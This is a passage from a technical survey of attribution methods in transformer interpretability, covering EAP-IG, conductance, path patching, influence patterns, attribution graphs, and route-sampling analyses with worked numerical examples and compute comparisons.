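Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combine EAP with integrated gradients and call the method EAP-IG. For a clean and a corrupted prompt with the same number of tokens, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every component *u*, which gives *z*ᵤ and *z*′ᵤ.
2. For each *k* from 1 to *m*, mix the token embeddings of the two prompts, with *k*/*m* of the clean ones and the rest from the corrupted ones.
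3. Run the model on each mixture and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of every component *v*.
4. Average the *m* gradients for each *v*.
5. For each edge, multiply the average gradient at *v* by *z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ, entry by entry, and add up the products.

Only the embeddings follow a straight line. The model computes its internal activations from the mixed embeddings, so they need not follow one. The last mixture is the clean prompt, so *m* = 1 gives plain EAP. With more steps, KL divergence becomes usable because its gradient isn't zero on the other mixtures.

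Hanna and colleagues use *m* = 5, far fewer than the 20 to 300 steps usual for IG on inputs. They suggest that five steps are enough because clean and corrupted activations lie closer together than a photograph and a black image, and because finding a good circuit doesn't require accurate scores. They also tried averaging only the gradients from the fully clean and fully corrupted runs, which worked about as well on five of their six tasks.

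The usual way of checking the number of steps isn't available for EAP-IG, because its scores needn't be complete even with infinitely many steps. Conductance multiplies the gradient at each point by the change in activation at that point. EAP-IG multiplies every gradient by a share of the same total difference, as if the activation moved from *z*′ᵤ to *z*ᵤ in a straight line at constant speed. The gradients, however, come from a curve. The example with *y*₁ = *x*, *y*₂ = *x*² and output *y*₁ × *y*₂ is enough to break the sum:

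| Method, applied to the two neurons | *y*₁ | *y*₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 |
| IG on a straight line through the hidden layer | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| EAP-IG's rule | ⅓ | ½ | ⅚ |

The average gradient for *y*₂ is ½, and EAP-IG multiplies it by the total change of 1. This doesn't account for *y*₂ changing most late in the path, when its gradient is largest. EAP-IG can still rank edges despite the missing sixth, but one can't read its scores as percentages of the difference between the two prompts.

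### One component at a time, or all together

A score should match the effect of intervening on one component if only that component moves along the integration path. In terms of gates, set gate *i* to *t* and keep all the others at 1. Later components still recompute their outputs. By completeness, integrating the slope for gate *i* from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1 gives

*F*(all gates at 1) − *F*(gate *i* at 0, all others at 1),

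which is exactly the leave-one-out effect with its sign reversed.

If all the gates move together, the slope for gate *i* is measured in networks where every other component is also partly switched off. The scores add up to *F*(all gates at 1) − *F*(all gates at 0). Each score is a share of this joint change and need not equal the effect of ablating that component alone.

The attention weight shows how much the two can differ. Suppose one earlier component contributes 4 to the score difference *d* and another contributes 2.

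| | Component adding 4 | Component adding 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both move together | 0.3317 | 0.1658 | 0.4975 |
| One moves, the other stays on | 0.1167 | 0.0155 | 0.1322 |

Removing the smaller component hardly changes the output, because a difference of 4 already saturates the softmax. Its joint score is more than ten times as large as the effect of removing it, because it shares the credit for saturating the softmax. Joint scores can also be too small, as when an answer needs both of two heads. If the output is the product of ten gates in a chain, ablating any one gate removes the whole output, but each gate gets a joint score of only 1/10.

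*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) uses the version with one moving component. McCann trained five small transformers to process strings of brackets and interpolated one component at a time from its dataset mean to its clean value, in 32 steps. The scores' correlation with the measured effects of mean ablation was above 0.9995 for every model, while attribution patching did much worse. On Pythia-70m, a small language model, the correlation across its six blocks was 0.98.

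These figures confirm a mathematical identity and don't reveal anything new about transformers. McCann acknowledges this, describing the test on a single model as a check of the numerical integration. One forward pass with the component ablated gives the same effect with no integration error. Interpolating a single component is therefore useful only for dividing its effect further, for example among the neurons of an MLP block.

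Joint scores are more informative when the question is what share of an effect each component contributed. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use them to explain why a head attends to a particular token. They scale all of the head's attention scores at one position from 0, which gives equal attention to every available token, to their actual values in 64 steps. At each step, an earlier component gets credit for what it adds to the chosen token's score, minus the attention-weighted average of what it adds to all the tokens' scores. A component that raises every score equally gets no credit, as it should, because the softmax ignores such a change. Franco and colleagues then remove the contributions with the most credit until the recalculated attention weight falls below a threshold.

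EAP-IG falls between the two versions. It mixes the embeddings, which makes all components move together, so it doesn't compute a leave-one-out effect. It also uses a fixed difference, so it doesn't compute a share of a joint change. It was proposed as a better estimate than EAP of the effect of patching one edge in an otherwise clean run, but only one of its *m* gradients comes from a clean run. It is therefore unsurprising that Hanna and colleagues found its errors as an estimate of patching were not consistently smaller than EAP's.

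### Interpolating activations instead of embeddings

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks and colleagues, 2024) interpolates inside the model. Its components are thousands of learned features, each active on only a few inputs. As Hanna and colleagues describe the method, the model runs on the clean prompt, but with the outputs of one sublayer, such as an attention block, replaced by a mixture of their clean and corrupted values. The method averages the gradients over *m* mixtures and multiplies the average by the total difference between the clean and corrupted values, as in EAP-IG.

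Here the fixed difference is correct because the activations move in a straight line. The scores of the components in a sublayer add up to the effect of patching that whole sublayer. But if two successive sublayers were interpolated at once, changes in the first would disturb the second, so the method has to repeat the calculation for each sublayer.

AutoCircuit, a software library by Miller and colleagues, avoids the repetition by mixing the outputs of all components at once. According to Hanna and colleagues' reading of the code, each component mixes its corrupted output with its current one, which already reflects the corruption of earlier layers. At a mixing factor of ½, the second of two linear components in sequence therefore passes on only a quarter of the clean signal. Here again, the gates move together. The scores would be complete across all layers if AutoCircuit multiplied each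 gradient by the current difference at that step, but it uses the original difference.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, change the shape of the integration path. For an edge in the John and Mary task, they found that the gradient stayed close to zero in the first and last fifths of the straight line. EAP-GP tries to avoid such flat stretches:

1. Start from the clean activation of *u*.
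2. Measure the squared distance between the model's current output and its output with the corrupted activation.
3. Move the activation by one unit of length in the direction that reduces this distance fastest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are *k* points, and average the gradient at *v* over them.
5. Multiply the average by the total difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

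Zhang and colleagues describe the path as ending at the corrupted activation, but the update rule doesn't ensure this. Every step has length 1, however far away the corrupted activation is, and the rule optimizes for a matching output, which a different activation might also produce.

The reason for avoiding flat stretches is also doubtful. Where the metric isn't changing, a gradient near zero is correct, and IG needs to include it to get the right average. In the softmax example, sampling only the steep part of the path, from *d* = 0 to *d* = 2, gives an average slope of 0.19. Multiplying by the total difference of 6 gives 1.14, more than twice the true change. Zhang and colleagues report more faithful circuits than those from EAP-IG, so their scores may still rank edges well, but they aren't better estimates of an integral.

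### What the methods cost

The table gives the approximate compute each method needs for one prompt pair in GPT-2 small. Methods that integrate use five steps, and a gradient counts as three forward passes. The model has 156 heads and MLP blocks in total, and the MLP blocks contain 36,864 neurons.

| Method | What moves | Forward passes, 156 heads and MLP blocks | Forward passes, 36,864 neurons |
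|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching or EAP | Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| EAP-IG | All embeddings | 16 | 16 |
| Conductance | All embeddings | 16 | 16 |
| IG on one sublayer at a time | One sublayer | 360 | 180 |
| IG on one component at a time | One component | 2,340 | 553,000 |
| Activation patching | One component, in a single jump | 160 | 37,000 |

For whole heads and MLP blocks, patching every component takes less compute than integrating sublayer by sublayer, and it measures the effect instead of estimating it. Gradient methods become more useful for neurons and edges. EAP-IG scores all of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small with the same 16 passes.

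Conductance takes about as much compute as EAP-IG and is complete within a layer. Its only extra requirement is saving the activations at each step, so that each gradient can be multiplied by the change in activation since the previous step instead of by the total difference. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the same method can also score several neurons in one layer together, or a chain of neurons across layers.

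### Attribution to layers and between tokens

Two methods from 2026 apply IG to whole layers. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, divides the probability of a predicted token among layers. The method takes the residual stream at one position after several chosen layers and connects these vectors by straight lines, starting from an average vector as the baseline. At every point it applies only the final normalization and the unembedding, skipping all the blocks in between. The integral along each line is the difference between the probabilities at its two ends, so a layer's score is simply

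probability read out after this layer − probability read out after the previous chosen layer.

The scores add up exactly, and the default version computes them without gradients. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", the word "capital" scored 0.96 at layer 12. Layer 12 was the earliest layer chosen, so the score means that the word was readable by then, not that layer 12 produced it. Nguyen acknowledges that the method ignores whatever a layer contributes through later blocks. A layer that stores a fact for a later head to use may score zero, even though ablating that layer would remove the answer.

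In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) introduce Layer-wise Integrated Gradients, which instead scores how much each token contributes to each other token's vector within a single layer. IG needs a single number as its output, so they use the distance between the token's output vector and its output vector at the baseline. They calculate shares for the attention heads and for the step from the heads through the MLP block to the next layer, multiply the two, and sum over heads. They then compare the result with IG applied to the whole layer at once.

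In tests on BERT, the two calculations agreed best when the attention baseline replaced every token's vector with that of the token receiving the information. This baseline makes the receiving token's own contribution zero, so Suzuki and colleagues have to estimate it separately. Because the output is a distance, the scores measure how strongly one token changes another's vector, whether or not the change affects the model's prediction.

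## Measuring the importance of a route through the network

Scores for single edges can't always show which chain of components produced an answer. Suppose heads A and B both feed head C, which feeds heads D and E. High scores on all four edges don't show whether D receives A's information or B's. Scoring whole routes could show this, but a transformer has far more routes than edges, and its output doesn't automatically divide among them.

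### How many routes there are

If a route can pass through or skip each of the 24 blocks of GPT-2 small, the model has 2²⁴ routes, the 17 million counted earlier. There are many more if we split the attention blocks into heads. At a block with *H* heads, a route can skip the block or enter any head through its query, key or value input, so it has 3*H* + 1 options. An attention-only model with two layers of 8 heads therefore has 25 × 25 = 625 routes. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each attention block, which gives 37 options there and 2 at each MLP block. That is 74 options per layer and 74¹² routes over 12 layers, or about 2.7 × 10²². Tracking token positions multiplies the number again, because a head can take information from any earlier position.

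The number of edges grows much more slowly than the number of routes. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) counts 3*H* + 2 edges in the first layer and describes the growth after that as quadratic. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of edges but squares the number of routes.

### When the output is a sum over routes

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, write out the case in which every block is linear. With two blocks *A*₁ and *A*₂, an embedding *E* and an unembedding *U*, the network multiplies its input by

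*UE* + *UA*₁*E* + *UA*₂*E* + *UA*₂*A*₁*E*.

Each term is one route, and the size of the term measures the route's importance.

When routes meet at a nonlinear block, their separate effects don't simply add up to the block's output. If a block squares its input, and one route brings it 1 while another brings it 2, the output is 9. Squaring the two contributions separately gives only 1 + 4 = 5. The missing 4 comes from the interaction between the routes and belongs to both together.

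Chen, Xu and colleagues approximate each nonlinear block with Taylor polynomials, one centered on each incoming contribution. A weighted average of these polynomials gives one term per route, plus a remainder. The remainder generally doesn't vanish as the polynomials' order increases, so they present the method as a way of rewriting the network rather than approximating it. The terms also depend on the averaging weights, which the researcher chooses.

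A more common solution is to freeze the nonlinear parts at their values on one prompt. With its attention weights fixed, a head only multiplies its input by a constant matrix. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) multiply these matrices along a route to find the direction in a token's vector that raises, for example, the logit of "she" over "he". Where a route passes through an MLP block, they use the block's derivative instead, so the result is approximate. They found that the rescaling before each block hardly affects the direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means identical). But a sum computed with these frozen values describes only one run, so it omits any change an ablation would cause in where a later head attends.

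By the chain rule, the gradient of the output at any one point is an exact sum over routes, even when the blocks are nonlinear. Each route contributes the product of the derivatives along its edges.

### Copying out the shared parts

For interventions there is another representation that stays exact without freezing anything. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call it "treeified". Wherever several later components read the same output, they copy the whole computation behind it, so that each reader has its own copy. For the network with two blocks, *f*₀ and *f*₁, this gives

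*G*(*x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = *x*₀ + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *f*₁(*x*₂ + *f*₀(*x*₃)).

Each route now has its own copy of the input. If all four copies are the same, *G* equals the original network. Changing only *x*₃ changes what travels through *f*₀ and then *f*₁, but not the direct contribution of *f*₀ to the output.

In the copied-out network, *f*₁ still combines *x*₂ and *f*₀(*x*₃), so the output isn't a sum over routes. The effect of changing one route can depend on the values on the others, so the effects of changing each route alone may not add up to the effect of changing them all together.

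### Path patching

Path patching tests a claim that a chosen set of routes is enough to explain a behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues feed the clean input to the chosen routes and a corrupted input to all the others, then run the copied-out network. If the claim is right, the output shouldn't change. They report

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the other routes corrupted) / (average change with all routes corrupted).

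A score of 100% means that the output never changed. The score can be negative, because corrupting some routes can do more damage than corrupting them all. The method recomputes every nonlinear step, so it measures a real causal effect, which the causality theorist Judea Pearl calls a path-specific effect. The network may still combine activations that never occur together on real text.

All the corrupted routes receive the same corrupted input. This matters when routes cancel each other. Suppose one route carries *x* straight to the output and another carries −*x*. Corrupting either one alone changes the output, so each looks important, but corrupting both with the same input leaves the output unchanged. Using the same input also saves computation, because the software can calculate each part the routes share just once.

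The main experiment concerned induction. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 is much more confident of "athan" than it would be after "N" alone. The standard explanation involves two heads:

1. A head in an early layer attends from "athan" to the token before it, and records at the position of "athan" that "N" came before.
2. At the second "N", an induction head in a later layer attends to the position with this record and copies the token there, "athan".

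Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this on the small attention-only model with 625 routes, using 100,000 web texts. They corrupted only routes through the model's two induction heads, and measured the absolute change in the loss at every token. They then allowed more and more routes to matter:

| Routes that keep the clean input | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Those in the standard explanation | 28.2% |
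| Also from the same tokens through the other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Also from up to three neighbouring tokens, for queries and keys | 55.2% |
| Also from a candidate token to the keys of one induction head | 73.5% |

The last row reflects a second behaviour: one of the induction heads also attends to words that tend to recur, such as names, regardless of what came before them. In a text about the Newport Folk Festival and the Newport Jazz Festival, both kinds of attention affect the prediction after a repeated "Newport".

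The later scores call for some caution, because the researchers chose the additions after seeing where the earlier versions failed, and a hypothesis that includes every route scores 100% by definition. The first row is more informative, because it shows that a widely accepted explanation covers less than a third of what these two heads do. The measure is also strict, because a higher loss on one token can't cancel a lower loss on another.

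### Influence patterns in BERT

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, score routes with gradients. For a route from a word's embedding *x* through the nodes *n*₁, …, *n*ₖ to the output *F*, the influence is the average of

∂*F*/∂*n*ₖ × … × ∂*n*₂/∂*n*₁ × ∂*n*₁/∂*x*

along the straight line from an all-mask baseline to the actual sentence. The embeddings of all the words move together, and nothing inside the network stays frozen. If two successive nodes in the list aren't neighbours, the derivative between them covers every route that connects them, so the same formula can score a bundle of routes.

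This method scores a route by averaging its gradient along an integration path, so it uses both meanings of "path". For routes through one internal node, multiplying the score by the change in the embedding and summing over all the words gives the node's conductance. Summing instead over all the routes from one word gives that word's IG score. IG therefore divides the change in output exactly among the routes, even in a nonlinear network. However, a route's share is based on average slopes rather than the effect of cutting the route.

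For a sentence of about ten words, Lu and colleagues count at least a million routes in a graph whose nodes are the token vectors at each layer, and at least 10¹¹ if the graph also includes the attention heads. They search greedily:

1. Start with all the routes from one word to the output.
2. Try each token position in the next layer, and keep the one whose routes have the largest total influence.
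3. Repeat until the last layer.
4. Between each pair of chosen positions, pick the most influential attention head or the skip connection, which copies a token's vector to the next layer.

An ordinary shortest-path algorithm would work if each edge had one fixed number, but a route's score is calculated by multiplying the edges' slopes at each point on the integration path and then averaging the products. For example, suppose two edges have slopes of 1 and 0 at one point, and 0 and 1 at another. Each edge has an average slope of ½, and multiplying these averages gives ¼, but the product is 0 at both points, so the route's score is 0.

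The greedy routes had more influence than almost all of 1,000 random ones. This is weak evidence that they are the best, because there are so many possible routes. In a six-layer BERT choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are", the greedy routes carried 16% to 21% of the positive influence, though they made up less than two millionths of all routes. Across all tasks, 75.4% of the nodes in the detailed routes were skip connections, so most of the influence stayed at the same token position from one layer to the next.

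Lu and colleagues also zeroed every node outside the routes from words that favoured the correct answer. In the graph of token vectors, the model still got 96% to 100% of the verbs right, as the full model did. Keeping nodes with high conductance instead gave 88% to 93%, and keeping random nodes gave 55% to 60%, close to chance. When they separated the heads as well, accuracy fell to between 56% and 70%.

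These accuracies measure how well the remaining nodes support the right answer, not how closely they reproduce the full model. When choosing between "himself" and "herself", the reduced model was right 99% of the time and the full model only 73%. The selection had removed routes from words that favoured the wrong answer, even though the full model used those routes in its computation.

### Attribution graphs

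Ameisen and colleagues sum all the routes at once, instead of listing them, in a simplified model that replaces the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a separately trained network whose features are each active on few inputs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. For each prompt, they add error terms that correct the transcoder's errors, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors. The simplified model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

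The edge from one feature to another is the activation of the first times a weight, which sums every route between them through attention heads and skip connections. A backward pass calculates this sum without listing the routes. To include routes that pass through other features, Ameisen and colleagues:

1. replace every edge with its absolute value
2. divide the edges entering each node by their total, so that they sum to 1
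3. put the results in a matrix *A*
4. calculate *B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix.

An entry of *A*² sums the products along all two-step routes between two nodes, an entry of *A*³ does the same for three-step routes, and so on. If a node gets 25% of its input directly from a token and 75% from a feature, and the feature gets half its input from that token, the token's influence on the node is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

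The absolute values in step 1 keep strong positive and negative routes from cancelling in the ranking. The scores therefore measure how much passes along the routes rather than how the output would change. For example, a token that adds 5 to a logit by one route and subtracts 5 by another gets a large influence score, even though its net effect is zero.

In an 18-layer language model with a single transcoder of 10 million features for all layers, the routes from tokens to output averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. The input tokens accounted for 61% of the influence on the output, compared with 37% with separate transcoders, and the rest came from error terms that the graph doesn't explain. Training a single transcoder for all layers takes an estimated 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours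 for one with 9 billion.

To compare the graphs with the original model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured how later features responded. These responses had a rank correlation of 0.72 with influence. In another test, they made the same changes to the activations of the original model and the model the graphs describe. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions in both models (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Influence is therefore a fairly good guide to which features to ablate, but less reliable for predicting the effects many layers later.

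Induction shows the main gap in a graph built with frozen attention patterns. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends in "Aunt", the graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally". It omits the reason for the link, which is that a head attends to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". That fact affects the prediction only through where the head attends. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested an explanation of induction with three kinds of route, leading into the induction head's queries, keys and values. Freezing the attention patterns removes the routes into the queries and keys and keeps only those into the values.

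### Passing messages along one route

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, calculate the effect of changing a single route in the original model. IPE stands for "isolating path effects". If the route runs through components 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is

Δ₁ = *f*₁(*x*₁′) − *f*₁(*x*₁)

Δ₂ = *f*₂(*x*₂ + Δ₁) − *f*₂(*x*₂)

Δ₃ = *f*₃(*x*₃ + Δ₂) − *f*₃(*x*₃)

where *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the components' inputs in the clean run and *x*₁′ is the first component's input in the corrupted run. Adding Δ₃ to the final residual stream gives the changed output. To delete the route instead of corrupting it, one starts with Δ₁ = −*f*₁(*x*₁).

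Each component on the route receives the change from the previous one, while its other inputs stay at their clean values. In the corrupted version, this is path patching with exactly one route corrupted. The result is therefore a leave-one-out effect for that route, with all the nonlinear steps recomputed, and each evaluation runs only the components on the route.

Brunello and colleagues tested IPE on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had traced this task by hand to a circuit of 26 heads. IPE found 97.5% of the components in that circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. These figures don't show how many components outside the circuit IPE included.

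They then gave each edge the summed scores of its routes and entered the ranking in a public benchmark, which checks how well a model performs with only the top-ranked edges. Higher scores are better:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 1.82 | 1.63 |
| Patching every edge | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| IPE with a corrupted prompt | 2.24 | 0.35 |

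IPE performed nearly as well as patching every edge on GPT-2 small, but barely better than random on Qwen2.5, which has more layers. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges. Lowering its threshold would find more, but the number of routes to evaluate grows exponentially as the threshold falls.

UNPACK, which Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, introduced, makes no change to the model at all. It works backwards from one forward pass:

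1. Give each component credit for its direct contribution to the target logit.
2. Divide a head's credit among the positions it attends to, and an MLP block's credit among its neurons.
3. Divide each of these shares among the earlier components, according to how much they contributed to the head's queries, keys and values or to the neuron's input.
4. Repeat until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

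Unlike attribution graphs, UNPACK accounts for how earlier components influence where a head attends. But the way it divides credit is partly conventional, since the version that uses all three inputs to a head gives each a third, regardless of which mattered more on the prompt. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, dividing by their sum would produce very large shares, so UNPACK sets a minimum for the divisor. Without this minimum, the contrast between the first and second mention of the repeated name reversed.

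On 100 John and Mary prompts in GPT-2 small, the name that should come next received the most credit 97% of the time, compared with 21% for the best version using only keys. Chen, van Stein and Plaat also checked the connections in the hand-traced circuit. For example, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice and pass this information to heads that steer attention away from that name. UNPACK found the expected sources in at least 95% of cases, with a median rank of 3 or better. But a source counted as found if it ranked anywhere in the top 100, and the researchers looked only at the type of input where they already expected the connection.

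Chen, van Stein and Plaat tested their scores for how strongly one component influences later ones in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each score with the damage caused by cutting the corresponding link, and found an average rank correlation within a layer of between 0.72 and 0.96. This supports the scores for single steps, but it doesn't test the credit that UNPACK assigns to whole routes. They acknowledge that their method describes what the model computed, not what it would compute after an intervention.

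| Method | What stays fixed | Causal effect in the original model? | Work for one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path patching | The input to the chosen routes | Yes, of corrupting all other routes | One copied-out run per hypothesis |
| Influence patterns | Only the weights | No | About half a minute per sentence in a six-layer BERT |
| Attribution graphs | Attention patterns, normalization factors and error terms | No, the effect is in the simplified model | One backward pass per active feature, after training the transcoder |
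| IPE | Everything outside the route | Yes, of changing one route | One short calculation per candidate route |
| UNPACK | The whole forward pass | No | One forward pass, plus scores for all pairs of components |

### How a search can miss routes

Scoring 10²² routes one by one is infeasible, so every search discards most of them without scoring them. Brunello and colleagues start at the output and extend a route backwards one component at a time, dropping it as soon as its score falls below a threshold. They assume that a complete route contributes no more than the partial route it extends. This assumption fails when routes cancel. If a head receives +5 by one route and −5 by another, its contribution may be zero, in which case the search drops both routes. They also tried searching forwards from the input, but an exact score for an unfinished route would need a full forward pass, and a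 gradient approximation did poorly in the early layers.

The greedy search in BERT has a similar problem. If a position has one route with an influence of 10 and another with −9, its total is only 1, so the search chooses a position with a total of 2 instead and never finds the strongest route.

Redundancy is harder to deal with because it can't be detected from the scores. If either of two routes is enough for the right answer, both score zero, just as two redundant heads do under ablation. A search that removes edges one at a time discards the first route without any loss, then keeps the second because it has become essential. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components. Any majority explains the output perfectly, so the smallest successful explanation leaves out the remaining voters even though they do the same work. In their test of how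 GPT-2 small completes a range of numbers, 8 of the 144 heads were enough to explain 98.0% of the effect, but the other 136 may also have contributed.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe such cases as logic gates. In an OR gate any one input is enough, in an AND gate all are necessary, and in an ADDER gate the contributions add up. They prove that corrupting parts of the clean run can recover complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, while restoring parts of the corrupted run does the opposite. Both directions recover ADDER gates. They therefore search in both directions and compare the results. Edges found only by corrupting belong to AND gates, edges found only by restoring belong to OR gates, and edges found by both belong to ADDER gates. This roughly doubles the computation, and it misclassifies edges if one search is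 stricter than the other.

Combining the two directions still isn't enough when gates are nested. Suppose the answer requires (*a* and *b*) or (*c* and *d*). Corrupting any one of the four changes nothing because the other pair still works, and restoring any one changes nothing because its partner is still corrupted. Only tests on pairs show that any of them matters, and the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the size of the group.

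Thresholds also discard effects that are spread across many routes. If a thousand routes each add 0.001 to a logit difference, a threshold of 0.01 removes all of them, even though their total effect is 1. A score for a whole component or edge would include these routes. Sampling routes at random can estimate their total effect without finding each one.

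## Sampling routes and masks, and how this relates to integrated gradients

One can estimate the combined effect of a thousand weak routes by measuring a random sample of them and scaling up. Researchers first sampled routes to find out whether long ones matter at all. Later work instead samples masks, each of which assigns a gate value to every component. Either kind of sample can estimate a component's IG score or its leave-one-out effect, depending on how one weights the draws.

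### Long and short routes

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image networks whose blocks add their outputs to a running sum, as a transformer's blocks do. Their main network had 54 blocks and therefore 2⁵⁴ routes. Most routes enter about half the blocks, and more than 95% pass through 19 to 35 of them. To measure a single route of length *k*, they used this procedure:

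1. Run a batch of images forward through the whole network.
2. Pick *k* blocks at random.
3. On the backward pass, send the gradient only through those *k* blocks, and take the skip connection around all the others.
4. Record the size of the gradient that reaches the input.

They took 1,000 measurements for each route length and found that the size fell roughly exponentially with the number of blocks. They then multiplied the average size at each length by the number of routes of that length. Routes through 5 to 17 blocks contributed almost all of the total, though they make up only 0.45% of all routes.

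This total adds up the sizes of gradients, but gradients from different routes can point in opposite directions and cancel, so the 5-to-17 range might not describe the actual gradient. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Veit and colleagues trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, which centres the route lengths on 11.5. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training. Long routes are therefore unnecessary for training, though a trained network might still use them.

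Deleting any one block from the trained network barely changed its error, except for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. In VGG, which has no skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. If one deletes *d* of *n* blocks at random, the expected fraction of routes of length *x* that survive is

C(*n* − *d*, *x*) / C(*n*, *x*),

where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* blocks out of *n*. With 10 of the 54 blocks gone, about 34% of the routes of length 5 survive, 1.5% of those of length 17, and 0.04% of those of length 27. The network's error was still only around 20%. After 20 deletions its performance collapsed.

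*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) similarly writes the output of a network with only attention heads and skip connections as an exact sum over routes. Each term multiplies the token vectors by the attention weights and value matrices of the heads on the route. With *L* layers of *H* heads, C(*L*, *l*) × *H*ˡ routes pass through exactly *l* heads. An attention-only network with the shape of GPT-2 small would have 144 routes through one head and about 9 trillion through 12, which is 38% of all its routes.

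"Attention Is Not All You Need" proves that long routes tend to lose information. A head gives each token a weighted average of the vectors at all positions, so the tokens become more alike. Their attention weights then become more similar too, and the next head gives them all nearly the same average. Under the theorem's conditions, the distance from a state in which all tokens are identical is, after each layer, at most a constant times the cube of what it was before. If the constant is 1, a distance of 0.5 falls to at most 0.125 after one layer and about 0.002 after two. Skip connections prevent this collapse by providing short routes, and MLP blocks can slow it down.

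Dong and colleagues then tested routes in small six-layer networks trained on three tasks: memorising random labels for 500 sentences, sorting eight letters, and finding which of ten points lie on the outline of the set. They replaced the full output with the sum of the outputs from a random set of routes of the same length. Routes through a single head reached accuracies above 80%, 60% and 65% on the three tasks, while long routes did little better than guessing.

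The long routes may still have been useful. The networks learned to use the sum of all routes, so a long route could fail on its own and still correct the shorter ones. A short route can also depend on a lot of earlier computation, because the attention weights come from the full network. For example, an induction head that copies a token forms a route of length 1, but it finds the right token only because an earlier head supplied information to its keys.

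In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on school maths problems, and measured how much each later layer's contribution to the residual stream changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed these contributions much more than skipping one in the second half, though both affected the prediction about equally. This suggests that late layers work mostly independently of one another, so routes through one late layer matter more than routes through several. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier tokens barely affected later tokens, except for some layers at the very top.

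Csordás and colleagues found no tendency for models to use deeper layers on harder maths problems or on questions that need more facts in sequence. Such a tendency would be expected if models solved problems by building one step on another. They also examined single prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, using IG and an intervention that replaces one token's residual stream with an average. In an arithmetic problem, both methods indicated that all the tokens matter until about the middle of the network, whichever step they belong to. The results were less clear for a question that combined two facts. These findings describe how the model uses its layers, but a model can also build on an earlier result by writing it out as text.

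### Two blocks worked by hand

A small linear example gives the exact relation between routes, IG and leave-one-out effects. The input is 1. The first block multiplies what it reads by 0.5, the second by 2, and each adds its result to the stream. The stream goes from 1 to 1.5 to 4.5. With a gate on each block, the output is

*F* = (1 + 0.5*g*₁)(1 + 2*g*₂) = 1 + 0.5*g*₁ + 2*g*₂ + *g*₁*g*₂.

Each of the four terms corresponds to one route. Closing the first gate lowers the output from 4.5 to 3, a loss of 1.5, and closing the second lowers it to 1.5, a loss of 3. IG sets both gates to *t* and moves *t* from 0 to 1. The slope for *g*₁ is 0.5 + *t*, which averages 1, and the slope for *g*₂ is 2 + *t*, which averages 2.5.

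| Route | Contribution | Loss without block 1 | Loss without block 2 | IG, block 1 | IG, block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block 1 only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Block 2 only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both blocks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |

The same holds for any number of linear blocks. A route that passes through *k* blocks and contributes *c* appears in *F* as *c* times the product of its *k* gates. The slope of *F* with respect to one of these gates is *c* times the product of the other *k* − 1. For a leave-one-out effect, the other gates are all at 1, so each block gets the full *c*. For IG, they are all at *t*, and the average of *c* × *t*ᵏ⁻¹ as *t* goes from 0 to 1 is *c*/*k*, so IG divides the route's contribution equally among its *k* blocks.

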